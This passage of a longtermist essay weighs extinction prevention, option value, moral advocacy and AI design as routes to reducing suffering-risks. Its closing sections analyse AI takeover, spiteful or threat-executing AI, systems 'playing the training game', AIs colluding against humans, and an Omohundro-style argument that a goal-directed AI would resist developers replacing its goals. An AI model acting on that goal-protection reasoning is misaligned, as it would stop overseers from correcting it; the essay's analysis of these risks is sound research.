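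These probabilities are personal judgements. In a note to Forethought's edition of the essay, MacAskill warns that the most likely causes of human extinction would also seriously threaten other life on Earth. An asteroid is a relatively hopeful case, because humans evolved about 66 million years after the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs and killed about 75% of species. But only an intelligent species could look back on such a recovery, so we can infer little about the odds from this one success.

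Timing also limits the discount. If humanity would last only another million years, a species that replaced it after 50 million years would barely affect the value of saving humanity now. In the duration formula, the recovery rate would be far below the failure rate. The full 75% discount applies only if human civilisation, once saved, would last so long that the wait for a replacement is negligible. On the main estimate, the full discount would reduce the survey's benefit from 500 million lives per $100 to 125 million, which is still very large.

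Human extinction would not guarantee an end to s-risks, because another civilisation might follow humanity and cause vast suffering itself.

### AI takeover

An AI takeover is often listed among extinction risks, but the long-term reason to prevent it is different, because an AI system that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation. Humans might also survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a scenario in which the AI leaves the future almost worthless but conserves human beings, much as people conserve giant pandas.

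Someone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future therefore has to believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human-controlled one. This applies even if the AI civilisation had no conscious minds and so might be no better than an empty universe, because its lack of value would still come from what it was like. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. This figure assumes at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and that assumption includes a judgement about how good an AI civilisation would be.

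MacAskill uses this to challenge people who think that only extinction has predictable long-term effects. If they can tell that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, it is unclear why they could never compare two human futures, such as one dominated by the United States and one by China. They might reply that human futures resemble one another much more than they resemble an AI's, but MacAskill answers that human futures probably still differ dramatically in value. A sceptic could accept this and insist that only the contrast with AI is clear enough to act on. Even so, the sceptic would be granting that an event this century could predictably change the quality of a lasting civilisation, which is what many s-risk proposals rely on.

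The case for asteroid detection requires less than this, because an asteroid doesn't leave a new civilisation in charge. But it still requires the survivors' prospects to be good on average, and *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* acknowledges that a future with humanity may be better or worse than one without it.

Someone has to keep the later risk of extinction very low, perhaps for thousands of centuries. No particular institution has to last that long, since many could do this in turn, as long as the protection continued.

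## Leaving the choice to later generations: when survival keeps options open

The case for asteroid detection requires the survivors to have good prospects on average. Someone who doubts that they do may still want to prevent extinction because survival has option value. Survivors can spend centuries studying whether the future will be good and change course if they conclude that it will be bad, which is impossible after extinction.

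In 2014 MacAskill pointed out that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out later or, more realistically, greatly reduce its population. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, quotes both passages and criticises the argument. *The expected value of the long term future* gives a shorter version, in which "sufficiently unbiased descendants" could plausibly end existence if it turns out to be a harm.

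Burri (2019), in *The Option Value of Life*, makes a similar argument about a single person. When the future is uncertain, staying alive often has positive option value compared with dying right away, so it can be prudent even for someone whose future probably won't be bright. But that person keeps the option for their own use, whereas the people who keep humanity's options open leave them to later generations, who may want different things.

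More information is also worthless to someone who won't act on it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of an ice-cream seller who can rent a stall for $10. He would sell fifty cones if it is sunny, at a profit of $1 each before rent, and none if it rains. If sun and rain are equally likely, renting the stall earns him $15 on average. A perfect forecast would let him rent only on a sunny day, raising his average earnings to $20, so the forecast is worth $5. But it is worth nothing if he is too lazy to rent a stall in any weather.

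### The futures that nobody would correct

Later generations therefore need both the ability and the motivation to change course. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the option of not settling space. Using that option well would take more than a little progress in each of three areas. Later people would need to know better than we do whether settlement would be good, act on that knowledge despite strong economic incentives, and coordinate well enough to stop every group from setting out, since a single group could start the process.

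The main objection is that people who met all these conditions would probably not be living in a terrible future. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that if the inhabitants of a dystopia could reflect carefully and coordinate to stop the suffering, it is hard to see why things would have become so bad.

A formula makes the objection easier to assess. For each future that might follow survival, multiply

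(probability of that future) × (chance that people can act) × (chance that they would) × (harm avoided)

and add up the results. The numbers below are illustrative, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Future | Probability | Harm if nobody acts | Can act | Would act | Expected harm | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise and well coordinated | 50% | 10 | 90% | 90% | 5 | 4.05 |
| Divided and careless | 40% | 50 | 30% | 40% | 20 | 2.4 |
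| Ruled by a cruel power | 10% | 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.09 |

In the wise future, where the only harm comes from honest mistakes, the option removes 81% of the harm. In the cruel future it removes less than 0.1%, because the rulers could easily end the suffering but don't want to, and their victims have no power to end it. Since the cruel future contains 80% of the expected harm, the option removes only about 5% of the total.

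Brauner and Grosse-Holz also find that the option not to settle space has modest value. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option is worth 0.07.

Survival also leaves open the option of making things worse, which a comment on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* calls "option disvalue". According to another comment, even thoughtful people in full control of their future might endorse harsh retribution, or risk enormous suffering for enormous benefits. Rozendal adds that a few ambitious people could choose extinction even when the future looked excellent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the narrower option of staying out of space is very unlikely to have negative value, because people would have to give up space settlement for altruistic reasons in just the cases where settlement would have been good.

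### Partial corrections

The objection is strongest against the idea that a civilisation would end itself. But a correction only has to improve the future, and most surviving societies may be capable of that. Past societies abolished slavery while remaining unjust in many other ways. A later society might ban a cruel industry or redesign its digital workers so that they don't suffer.

Suppose that people in the divided future have a 42% chance of passing reforms that halve the harm, and that people in the cruel future have a 5% chance of passing reforms that remove a fifth of it. The total option value rises from 6.54 to 9.25, which is still only 7% of the expected harm. But if the cruel future has a probability of 1% instead of 10%, and the other 9 percentage points go to the divided future, that share rises to about 24%. The strength of this reply depends mainly on how much of the expected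 harm lies in futures that people cannot correct.

Lukas Gloor, whose essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* is quoted at length in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, thinks the worst outcomes will probably come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, after which compassionate people no longer have control. Still, he accepts that option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important. Some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and later people may make discoveries that change which risks seem most serious.

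The argument also works better for some kinds of doubt than for others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine someone who is unsure whether careful reflection would lead them to a view focused on preventing bad things or to a balanced view that also values creating good ones. This person is also unsure whether the future will belong to good actors, who share the values the person would reach on reflection, or to indifferent ones. The table gives their made-up values for settling space.

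| Correct moral view | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10, or 0 with the option |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it. If this person is sure that good actors will be in control and is unsure only about ethics, the option raises the average from 45 to 50 by removing all the harm. If indifferent actors are certain to be in control, the average is −52.5 with or without the option. The option-value argument is therefore quite strong for people who trust later generations more than their own moral views, but it gives very little reassurance to people whose main worry is who will be in charge.

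### Values that can lapse and return

Keeping options open doesn't require any particular values to last. But later choices will turn out well only if people with adequate values have enough power when those choices are made. Anyone who defends extinction prevention by its option value must therefore give some reason to expect this, which is part of the burden that seemed to fall only on s-risk work.

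It is a lighter burden than making one reform last, because adequate values can disappear and come back. Over a very long period, a protective norm that lasts 200 years on average and takes 300 to return will be in force about 40% of the time. In general, the share is

b / (a + b)

where a is the failure rate and b the recovery rate. At some distant date, the chance that the norm is in force will be about 40% whether or not anyone campaigns for it today. A high recovery rate makes a campaign for the norm less important, but it makes later generations more likely to use their options well.

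A norm that returns can help only if the choice is still open. If society has a 0.2% chance of making an irreversible mistake each year it lacks the norm, the norm has a 62.5% chance of returning first. Someone who relies on option value must therefore expect good values to be common in the future, or at least present at the decisive moments.

### Permanent suffering also closes options

Later generations can lose the ability to choose even if humanity survives. In a passage that also appears in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, DiGiovanni argues that typical human values tend to have lost control in futures with s-risks. If people settle distant stars before they have reflected together on their aims, the distances may severely limit their ability to coordinate afterwards. If AI systems permanently disempower humans, they may cause s-risks themselves, and humans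 will be unable to intervene.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a permanent state of suffering and an 80% chance that the future stays open. Someone can reduce either of the first two chances by one percentage point, which is then split between the other two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Either way, the chance of an open future rises by eight-ninths of a point. The remaining ninth is added to the chance of permanent suffering if the person worked to prevent extinction, and to the chance of extinction if they worked to prevent permanent suffering. On these numbers, the two projects preserve options equally well, so option value gives no reason to prefer preventing extinction. In practice, the choice would depend on which risk is larger or easier to reduce, and on how bad each outcome is.

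### What survival is worth on different moral views

Moral views disagree about how good survival is, and even about whether it is good. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, examines several of them, including critical-level utilitarianism, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Much of the disagreement between classical utilitarians and people with suffering-focused views fits into one expression:

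value of survival = H − k(S − S₀)

H is the happiness in a future with humanity, S is the suffering in that future, and S₀ is the suffering in a future without humanity. The weight k is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. For simplicity, the expression leaves out any happiness in a future without humans. In the table, H is 100 and S is 10.

| Weight on suffering (k) | No suffering without humanity (S₀ = 0) | More suffering without humanity (S₀ = 12) |
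|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 102 |
| 10 | 0 | 120 |
| 20 | −100 | 140 |

A classical utilitarian sets k at 1, so survival is very good in both columns. If extinction would end all suffering, survival is neutral when k is 10 and bad when k is higher. But if other species or a later civilisation would suffer even more in humanity's absence, survival is good at every k, and better the higher k is. On the strictest negative utilitarian view, only suffering counts, so H is irrelevant and survival is bad only if S is larger than S₀.

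Brauner and Grosse-Holz make what they call "wild guesses" about that question. They give a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things that matter morally, and suppose that altruists would then devote a quarter of their resources to relieving what is bad there. They also assume that future agents will put 40 times as many resources into altruistic aims as into the opposite. On these numbers, survivors prevent about twice as much suffering as they create, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz regard as an upper bound. The calculation counts only suffering that agents create on purpose, and including s-risks that arise as side effects could reverse the result.

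Even classical utilitarians can't assume that the future's expected value is positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation much like today's spreads through space and takes animals with it. The expected value was positive when they weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. The square root gives far more weight to the vast number of small wild animals whose lives may be bad, because an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human then counts for a thousandth as much as a human, rather than a millionth. They think future agents will probably care enough about welfare to make space settlement good on most views, but not on strongly suffering-focused ones.

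Someone who is unsure which view is right might average over them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that this person should give suffering more weight than a classical utilitarian would, since relieving suffering matters more than increasing happiness on some plausible views and matters less on no reasonable view. But they warn that the result can depend on how one compares the units of different theories. Survival has an average value of −5 if k is equally likely to be 1 or 20 and there would be no suffering without humanity. If the view with a k of 20 is rescaled so that suffering keeps its ordinary weight and happiness counts for a twentieth, the average is 42.5. Survival is still bad on the rescaled view, but the stakes are much lower.

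### Why suffering-focused authors oppose raising the risk

Suffering-focused authors argue against making extinction more likely, even if survival has negative value. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* concludes that people should put some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and it explicitly rejects increasing the risk of extinction.

Some of the reasons concern what survivors might do. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, argues that only humans or their successors could ever end the cruelties of life in the wild. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, no longer supports efforts to reduce extinction risks that don't involve AI, and he advises negative utilitarians to choose projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

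Other reasons not to cause extinction would apply even to someone who felt sure that extinction would be better. Nearly everyone else would consider any attempt to cause it a terrible wrong, and a person who might be mistaken about ethics should take that very seriously. An attempt would also discredit the cause of reducing suffering and destroy cooperation with people who hold other values, whose help that cause needs.

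An attempt to cause extinction would also probably fail and make the future worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that most of the dangers that could cause extinction are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than everyone. The survivors might develop powerful technology amid conflict and scarcity, with less concern for others than people have now, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz think would be bad even on strongly suffering-focused views. People with such views therefore have some reason to support preventing these catastrophes. They have a further reason to prevent an AI takeover, since a misaligned AI might create many digital minds without regard for whether they suffered.

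## Spreading moral concern: a value that must survive until it counts

Some people hope to reduce s-risks by changing what people care about, for example by widening moral concern to animals and digital minds, as Anthis and Paez (2021) recommend in *Moral circle expansion*. They define a community's moral circle as expanding when the community gives more consideration to beings that previously received less than full consideration. They want the circle to eventually include every being that can have good or bad experiences. According to DiGiovanni, this might matter so much because an s-risk can only happen if the agents who hold most of the power in the long-term future aren't motivated enough to prevent it.

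Another proposal is to promote a norm against risking immense suffering. A person could care about every sentient being and still reject such a norm. Anthis and Paez imagine choosing whether to create a world with a 99% chance that everyone in it has a life far better than the happiest human's and a 1% chance that everyone has a life far worse than anyone has ever had. Someone who cared equally about all the inhabitants might accept the gamble. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) gives a reason to refuse it. He thinks it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme harm, without their consent, for a benefit to others that doesn't relieve anything bad. Driving a little less carefully to get an injured person to hospital can be right, but driving that way to intensify someone's pleasure is not. The gamble resembles the second case, because the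 people who would suffer in the bad future are probably not the people who would have enjoyed the good one.

### From persuasion to a decisive choice

Both proposals can prevent suffering in the far future only if four things happen. Advocates must first persuade people. Those people, or the institutions they influence, must then adopt the concern and act on it. Each generation must pass it to the next. Finally, someone making a decision that will shape the future for a very long time must choose differently because of it.

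Persuasion often doesn't lead to adoption. Anthis and Paez report that about 87% of American adults believe farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as much as humans can. Yet about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at around 5–6% since 1999. But adoption may not require a majority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* suggests that convincing a small minority could bring a significant fraction of the benefits, since fairly cheap measures, such as stunning animals before slaughter, prevent a lot of suffering.

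The concern also has to spread to new kinds of beings as it passes down the generations. Anthis and Paez think one expansion of the moral circle makes the next more likely. They cite William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade and helped found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. But his example might only show that compassionate people join several movements. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* says it is unclear whether concern for animals would carry over to artificial minds, and suggests that advocates promote concern for all sentient beings.

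Even if the concern survives until the decisive choice, it might do harm. DiGiovanni warns that people who value the lives of digital minds might create more of them, and some of those minds might be miserable. If an AI system is trained to care about such minds, a small error in its goals could also lead it to cause them far more suffering than an indifferent system would.

### Erosion, and change that would have come anyway

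At the third step, transmission, s-risk work of this kind seems to need a stronger assumption than extinction prevention does. Anthis and Paez are fairly optimistic about transmission. They think societies are unlikely to stop including groups that have made large gains, such as women, people of colour and children, because the forces behind those gains seem likely to continue. These forces, which they take from the psychologist Steven Pinker, include commerce, strong government and the growing use of reason. They worry more about stagnation, in which the moral circle keeps growing but never reaches minds very unlike ours.

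The record of human groups may be a poor guide to the prospects of animals and digital minds. People who have won rights can vote, sue and protest to keep them, but chickens can't, and digital minds may not be able to either. Competition could also reduce concern for both groups, even if nobody argues against it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that decentralised competition might make the most "fit" values the most common. If a company pays to keep its digital workers from suffering, for example, a rival that doesn't may undercut it.

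A value can also last and still make little difference if others would have spread it later anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, would call such a value persistent but not very contingent. British abolitionism is a useful test of contingency. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that for most of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about the slave trade considered it unalterable. A small group in London began campaigning in the late 1780s, and nobody could have predicted how fast the movement would grow. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces the movement's timing to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath.

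Anthis and Paez add that the slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it in 1807, so economic change alone probably didn't end it. This is good evidence that the date of abolition depended on a moral campaign, but much weaker evidence that the trade would have continued indefinitely without that campaign, because another group might have succeeded in 1850 or 1900.

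If commerce and reason are strong enough to stop societies from abandoning a wider moral circle, as optimists believe, they may also be strong enough to widen it without a campaign. Suppose a society with the wider circle has a one in 10,000 chance of abandoning it each year, and a society without it has a one in 50 chance of adopting it unaided. A campaign that widens the circle then makes a difference for just under 50 years on average, even though the wider circle lasts for millennia.

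Some evidence suggests that concern for all sentient beings might not spread without help. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that past moral progress is not a reason to expect future people to converge on doing what is best. A commenter in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, predicts that a broader coalition will work on preventing extinction than on changing values. This would make extinction easier to prevent but leave fewer people to work on values if the present advocates gave up.

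A harmful practice can end sooner than the attitude behind it. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that cultured meat might make today's animal farming obsolete anyway. A campaign that ended it sooner would then have only a temporary effect on animals. But if people gave up animal farming because cultured meat was cheaper, they might never come to believe that animal suffering matters, and they would have no such belief to apply to digital minds.

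In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) doubts that changing long-term values would be desirable even if it were possible. Anthis and Paez summarise two of his reasons: people's values may change when they reflect, and advocates of competing values may cancel out one another's efforts. DiGiovanni takes the second problem seriously and recommends presenting neglected arguments and thought experiments that open-minded people would welcome whatever conclusion they reached. That should provoke less opposition, though it gives advocates less control over the result.

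### Dilution among later decision-makers

Baumann's dilution objection is a more general reason to expect early influence on values to be small. In *Thoughts on longtermism*, he illustrates it with the choice between lobbying a state government and a federal one. Federal policy affects more people, but more people are also trying to shape it.

Suppose a campaign has as much influence as 1,000 average people. In a world of ten billion, it determines one ten-millionth of what happens, which is worth about as much as determining everything for 1,000 people. In a civilisation of 10¹⁴ people, the campaign's share is 10,000 times smaller but the population is 10,000 times larger, so its influence is worth the same. A bigger future therefore doesn't make the campaign more valuable unless early people have more than an equal share of influence.

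Baumann thinks spreading moral concern now can affect the long-term future, because the present generation is a bottleneck with influence over everyone who comes later. But he admits this influence stays limited unless civilisation eventually reaches a steady state in which values and power stop drifting.

The bottleneck is also tighter for extinction than for values, because later generations can reconsider an attitude to digital minds, whether cruel or kind, but cannot reverse extinction. The many later decision-makers in Baumann's objection therefore raise both the failure rate, at which concern for digital minds is lost, and the recovery rate, at which it is regained.

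### A step in a good direction

A value can matter in the long run even if society soon moves on from it. In Tarsney's random walk, for example, one step up raises the expected level of a society's values at every later time.

To see how this could affect an s-risk, suppose a society's concern for other beings has a score from 0 to 10 that goes up or down by one each decade with equal probability. If the score ever reaches 10, the society protects all sentient beings permanently. If it ever reaches 0, the society permanently stops caring about them. From a score of 2, the chance of reaching 10 before 0 is 20%. A campaign that raises the score to 3 raises that chance to 30%. The score will leave 3 within a decade and will take about two centuries on average to reach 0 or 10, but the campaign's gain of ten percentage points doesn't shrink in the meantime.

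This result depends on both ends of the scale being permanent. If the society could recover from 0 and decline again from 10, the campaign's effect would gradually disappear. The result also depends on nothing pulling the score in a particular direction. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that moral progress is not a random walk in general, because many forces act on what people believe, and he regards good moral argument as one of the weaker ones. If those forces pulled the society a tenth of the way back towards its old level each decade, only about 12% of the expected gain would remain after two centuries.

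### Lasting until the decisive event

The best reply to worries about erosion is that a value only has to last until an event that settles the matter. In the 2025 symposium, MacAskill said that most of the long-term impact of today's choices comes through a "billiards dynamic", in which a difference made now on some issue affects a later lock-in event on the same issue. He suggested digital rights and the governance of space as plausible examples.

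Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives a possible historical example. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in modified form for about 250 years. If the country led the development of superintelligent AI and helped build lasting institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the far future through technology they could not have imagined.

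How much this helps depends on when the danger comes. Suppose there is a total risk of 1% that the world will enter a permanent suffering state. A newly adopted norm halves the yearly risk at first, and its effect then decays with a mean life of 100 years. This decay covers both the chance that society loses the norm and the chance that it would have adopted the norm anyway. If the danger falls evenly over the next T years, the norm removes

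0.5% × (100/T) × (1 − e^(−T/100))

of the risk. The 0.5% is what a permanent norm would remove, and the rest of the expression is the average share of the norm's effect that remains during the dangerous period. If T is 50 years, that share is 79%, and the norm removes about 0.39 percentage points. If T is 10,000 years, the share is 1%, and the norm removes about 0.005 points. The table adds other mean lives and a short period of danger that comes later.

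| When the 1% risk falls | Mean life of 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the next 50 years | 0.18 points | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Over the next 1,000 years | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Over the next 10,000 years | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Only between years 300 and 350 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

When the danger is near, even a norm that typically fades within a generation removes more than a third as much of it as a permanent norm would. The last row shows that for a short-lived norm to help much, the danger must be near as well as brief. If the decisive event is three centuries away, a norm with a mean life of 100 years does only a twentieth as much good as it would if the event were imminent.

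These figures assume that society has already adopted the norm. A campaign that raises the chance of adoption by one percentage point removes only a hundredth as much risk. A near danger also leaves less time for the campaign to succeed. If adoption takes 30 years and the danger falls within the next 50, the norm removes 0.18 points instead of 0.39. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that raising the chance of eventually achieving enough concern for all sentient beings could matter much more than achieving it sooner, partly because a movement that becomes too controversial may trigger a permanent backlash. That is good advice if the decisive event is distant, but if it is close, delay loses much more of the norm's benefit.

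Faster change might bring the event closer without making a norm any more likely to survive until then. Baumann (2019), in *How can we influence the long-term future?*, points out that new technology could compress the equivalent of thousands of years of history into a much shorter time, giving people alive now more influence. But norms might also fade faster during such change. A norm whose mean life fell from 100 years to ten would reduce a risk spread over the next 50 years by 0.10 points.

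### Evidence about the timing

Estimates of when values might stop changing differ widely. In 2019 Baumann guessed that, if humanity survives, the chance of a steady state within 1,000 years is below 50%. He was sceptical then that advanced AI would arrive soon, and AI's rapid progress since is a reason to put more weight on early dates. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He cites 2025 forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

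A society could have extremely capable AI and go on arguing about digital minds for thousands of years, so the arrival of such AI would not by itself show that the decisive event was near. Better evidence would be choices becoming hard to reverse, for example because governments were giving AI systems permanent authority to enforce particular rules, or because one small group was gaining control over everyone else. If countries kept reopening their early rules on digital minds and space, that would suggest a long period of danger in which any one campaign has little effect.

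The near case can dominate the calculation even if we aren't sure that the danger is near. With a 10% chance that the risk falls over the next 50 years and a 90% chance that it falls over the next 10,000, the norm removes about 0.044 points on average, and roughly nine-tenths of that comes from the near case. Baumann similarly suggests acting as if we can influence the eventual steady state, though he warns against giving much weight to arguments that rely on unlikely but high-stakes possibilities. The argument seems reasonable when the near case has a 10% chance, but at one in a million the near case would add almost nothing to the average.

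The mean life of a norm is easier to investigate. Effective Thesis' *Moral circle expansion*, a guide to research topics, includes the question of how far such changes persist. Researchers could compare places where an animal welfare law narrowly passed with places where one narrowly failed. If 82% of the difference between them remained after 20 years, and it decayed at a constant rate, its mean life would be about 100 years. The gap could close because the first group repealed its laws, which would be erosion, or because the second group passed its own, which would mean the campaigns had mainly brought forward a change that was already coming.

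Laws about farm animals are only indirect evidence of how people would treat digital minds. It would help to know whether people who come to care about animals also become more willing to protect artificial minds, and whether they remain willing when protection is expensive. The most relevant people to study are those likely to help make the decisive choices, such as AI developers and government officials, because their values could matter more than the general public's.

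## Designing AI systems that avoid causing suffering: safeguards that successors could drop

AI developers could also shape the far future directly through the systems they build. Some people who work on s-risks want developers to design early advanced AI so that it is very unlikely to cause suffering on a vast scale, whatever other goals it ends up with. DiGiovanni describes several ways an AI system might deliberately cause such suffering, and they call for different precautions.

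Training could accidentally give a system spiteful or vengeful goals, though hardly any developer would choose them. Suppose two systems train side by side and the developers keep whichever scores higher. Lowering the rival's score by ten points then helps a system as much as raising its own by ten, so the process favours systems that harm their rivals. Developers could remove this incentive by judging each system on its own score. Training on human writing could also teach a system to imitate human vengefulness, and DiGiovanni cites Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot as an early case.

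Even an AI system with no spite might cause suffering in a conflict. It could threaten to create miserable digital minds unless a rival gave way, then carry out the threat to make its future threats credible. One possible safeguard is to give a system a surrogate goal by training it to want to prevent some harmless event slightly more than the harm a rival might threaten. The rival then does best to threaten the harmless event, and carrying out that threat if bargaining breaks down causes no suffering.

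The remaining danger is a near miss, in which a system's goal is almost right. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so a system whose goal is far from the intended one probably won't try to increase suffering. But a system trained to reduce suffering has a goal defined in terms of suffering, and a single reversed sign could make it increase suffering instead. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. Designers could avoid goals that one small error would turn into the worst possible ones.

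DiGiovanni doubts that general work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) reliably reduces s-risks, because it can turn distant misses into near misses, which may be more likely to cause astronomical suffering. Suppose ten AI projects would each miss their intended goal by a long way, with a 0.1% chance each of leading to astronomical suffering. Better alignment methods turn eight of them into successes and two into near misses with a 1% chance each. Even if the successes carry no risk, the combined risk rises from about 1% to about 2%. Better alignment could also help a cruel person control a powerful system.

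### Why design looks like early leverage

Because software can be copied, a single decision about training might affect the behaviour of an enormous number of future agents, whereas a campaign to spread moral concern has to persuade people one at a time. Few organisations train the most capable systems, so someone who influences one of these organisations also faces less of the dilution that Baumann worries about.

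DiGiovanni's main reason is that if the first AI system able to make its own goals permanent arrives this century, the present generation will set its starting conditions. Even a rough change to the system's preferences, such as removing a tendency towards spite, could rule out some of the worst outcomes, so people might not need full control of its behaviour.

Like a protective norm, the safeguard only has to last until the event that settles the matter, in this case the building of that decisive system. For it to get that far and make a difference, all of the following must hold:

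- The trait survives any further training of the system that has it.
- Later systems inherit the trait, or the system that has it is itself the first one able to fix its goals.
- Competing systems without the trait do not prevail.
- Later designers, or an AI system itself, would not have supplied the trait anyway.

Further training can weaken a safeguard because developers usually train for something else. If a system negotiates better by making credible threats, training it to negotiate will tend to weaken any reluctance to carry them out.

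AI systems do not automatically inherit the traits of their predecessors. Copying a model copies its traits, but a company that trains a new model from scratch mostly carries over data, tests, written methods and staff habits, and a manager can drop some of these to save time. Until some system can protect its own goals, whether an AI trait lasts therefore depends largely on whether a company policy or a law lasts, and these are not obviously more durable than the norms that moral campaigners promote.

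Whether competitors prevail depends on how much the trait disadvantages a system that has it. A system that never carries out threats may lose bargaining power once its rivals find out, so selection would work against the trait. Surrogate goals are meant to avoid this disadvantage. They are an example of what DiGiovanni calls a safe Pareto improvement, a way of delegating decisions to AI systems that leaves every party better off than the default. A developer has no competitive reason to abandon such a measure if it works as intended, although rivals must believe that the surrogate goal is genuine. Even so, safeguards take some effort to build and test, and DiGiovanni warns that developers in a race tend to neglect measures that prevent rare disasters without improving average performance.

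The absence of spite may be easier to preserve than a surrogate goal. Since most possible goals aren't spiteful, a successor could lose the original safeguard and still not be spiteful. But then the successor might well have lacked spite even if nobody had worked on the problem.

### Whether anyone would do it anyway

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, examine this last possibility for conflicts between AGIs (artificial general intelligences). They argue that technical work aimed specifically at conflict is useful only if AGIs sometimes fail to avoid costly conflicts by themselves, and if aligning them with their overseers' intentions is either not enough to prevent those conflicts or not needed to reduce them.

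Very capable systems might not fight at all. Suppose two of them dispute a resource worth 100, and each would lose 20 in a fight, whoever wins. If both know that each has a 50% chance of winning, each expects to gain 30 from fighting, so both prefer an even split. But if each has private information that makes it believe it has an 80% chance, each expects to gain 60, and no division of the resource gives both that much.

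If each side could prove its real strength, this disagreement would end. Clifton and colleagues accept that AGIs could avoid some conflicts by credibly disclosing private information and binding themselves to agreements. However, adopting the tools for this might be strategically risky in an early period when several powerful systems are competing, and some of the obstacles are computational. Better disclosure and commitment also can't stop a system that prefers conflict, and they can't by themselves prevent fights that arise when the two sides fail to coordinate, for example because each has committed to a different idea of a fair split.

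Successful alignment would remove many of these dangers, since few overseers want their systems to start a catastrophic war. But Clifton and colleagues think aligned systems could still end up in conflicts that their overseers would reject on reflection. Developers might lock in an architecture that can't solve problems of information or commitment. A system might unintentionally corrupt its overseers' preferences, or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them.

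Aligned AI assistants might also be able to do this research much faster than people can today. In that case, early research would only provide the answers sooner. The research would make a lasting difference mainly if some system made an irreversible commitment before the assistants had done the work, or if overseers failed to ask them to do it.

If alignment fails, nobody can count on such assistants. Clifton and colleagues suggest that rough changes to early training might still make a misaligned system less spiteful. The changes would have to take effect before the system starts "playing the training game", which means behaving well because it understands what its trainers reward. A good trait has a better chance of lasting if alignment succeeds, but people outside s-risk work are then also more likely to supply it. They are less likely to do so if alignment fails, but the trait then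 has to last in a system that its developers don't control.

Clifton and colleagues expect disagreements about this work to be mostly about quantities, such as how likely different conflicts are and how much particular measures would help. They also note that making AI systems better at cooperating might help them collude against humans, so estimates of a measure's expected benefit have to account for its possible harm.

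### Systems that protect their goals

Once a system with a good trait is capable enough, it might preserve that trait itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the basic argument in 2008, and DiGiovanni relies on it. A goal-directed system compares plans by how well they serve its current goals. If it lets someone replace those goals, it will work towards something else, and its current goals will probably go unmet. So it has a reason to prevent this if it can, and to build successors that share its goals.

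For example, suppose a system expects to prevent 100 units of suffering if it keeps its current goal, but only 5 if a developer gives it a new one. Judged by its current goal, it should be willing to give up preventing as much as 95 of those units to avoid the change. A system that expected to create 100 units of suffering would have the same incentive to protect its goal.

If the decisive system has the right goals and protects them from change, its failure rate might be far lower than that of any human institution. Goal protection could also let AI systems enforce a constitution or a dictator's orders for a very long time. But if the system's goals are slightly wrong, goal protection would stop developers from correcting them. Developers who aren't yet sure they have the goals right therefore have good reason to build systems that accept correction, even though later developers could then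 remove a good trait as easily as a bad one.

The argument applies only to the extent that a system is an agent with stable goals, and only to what the system values for its own sake. A system that has no objection to cruelty, but learned to avoid cruel threats because its trainers penalised them, has no reason to give its successors the same habit once the penalties stop. A system that wants to preserve a goal could still fail, because it could make the same kinds of mistakes in designing its successor that human developers make.

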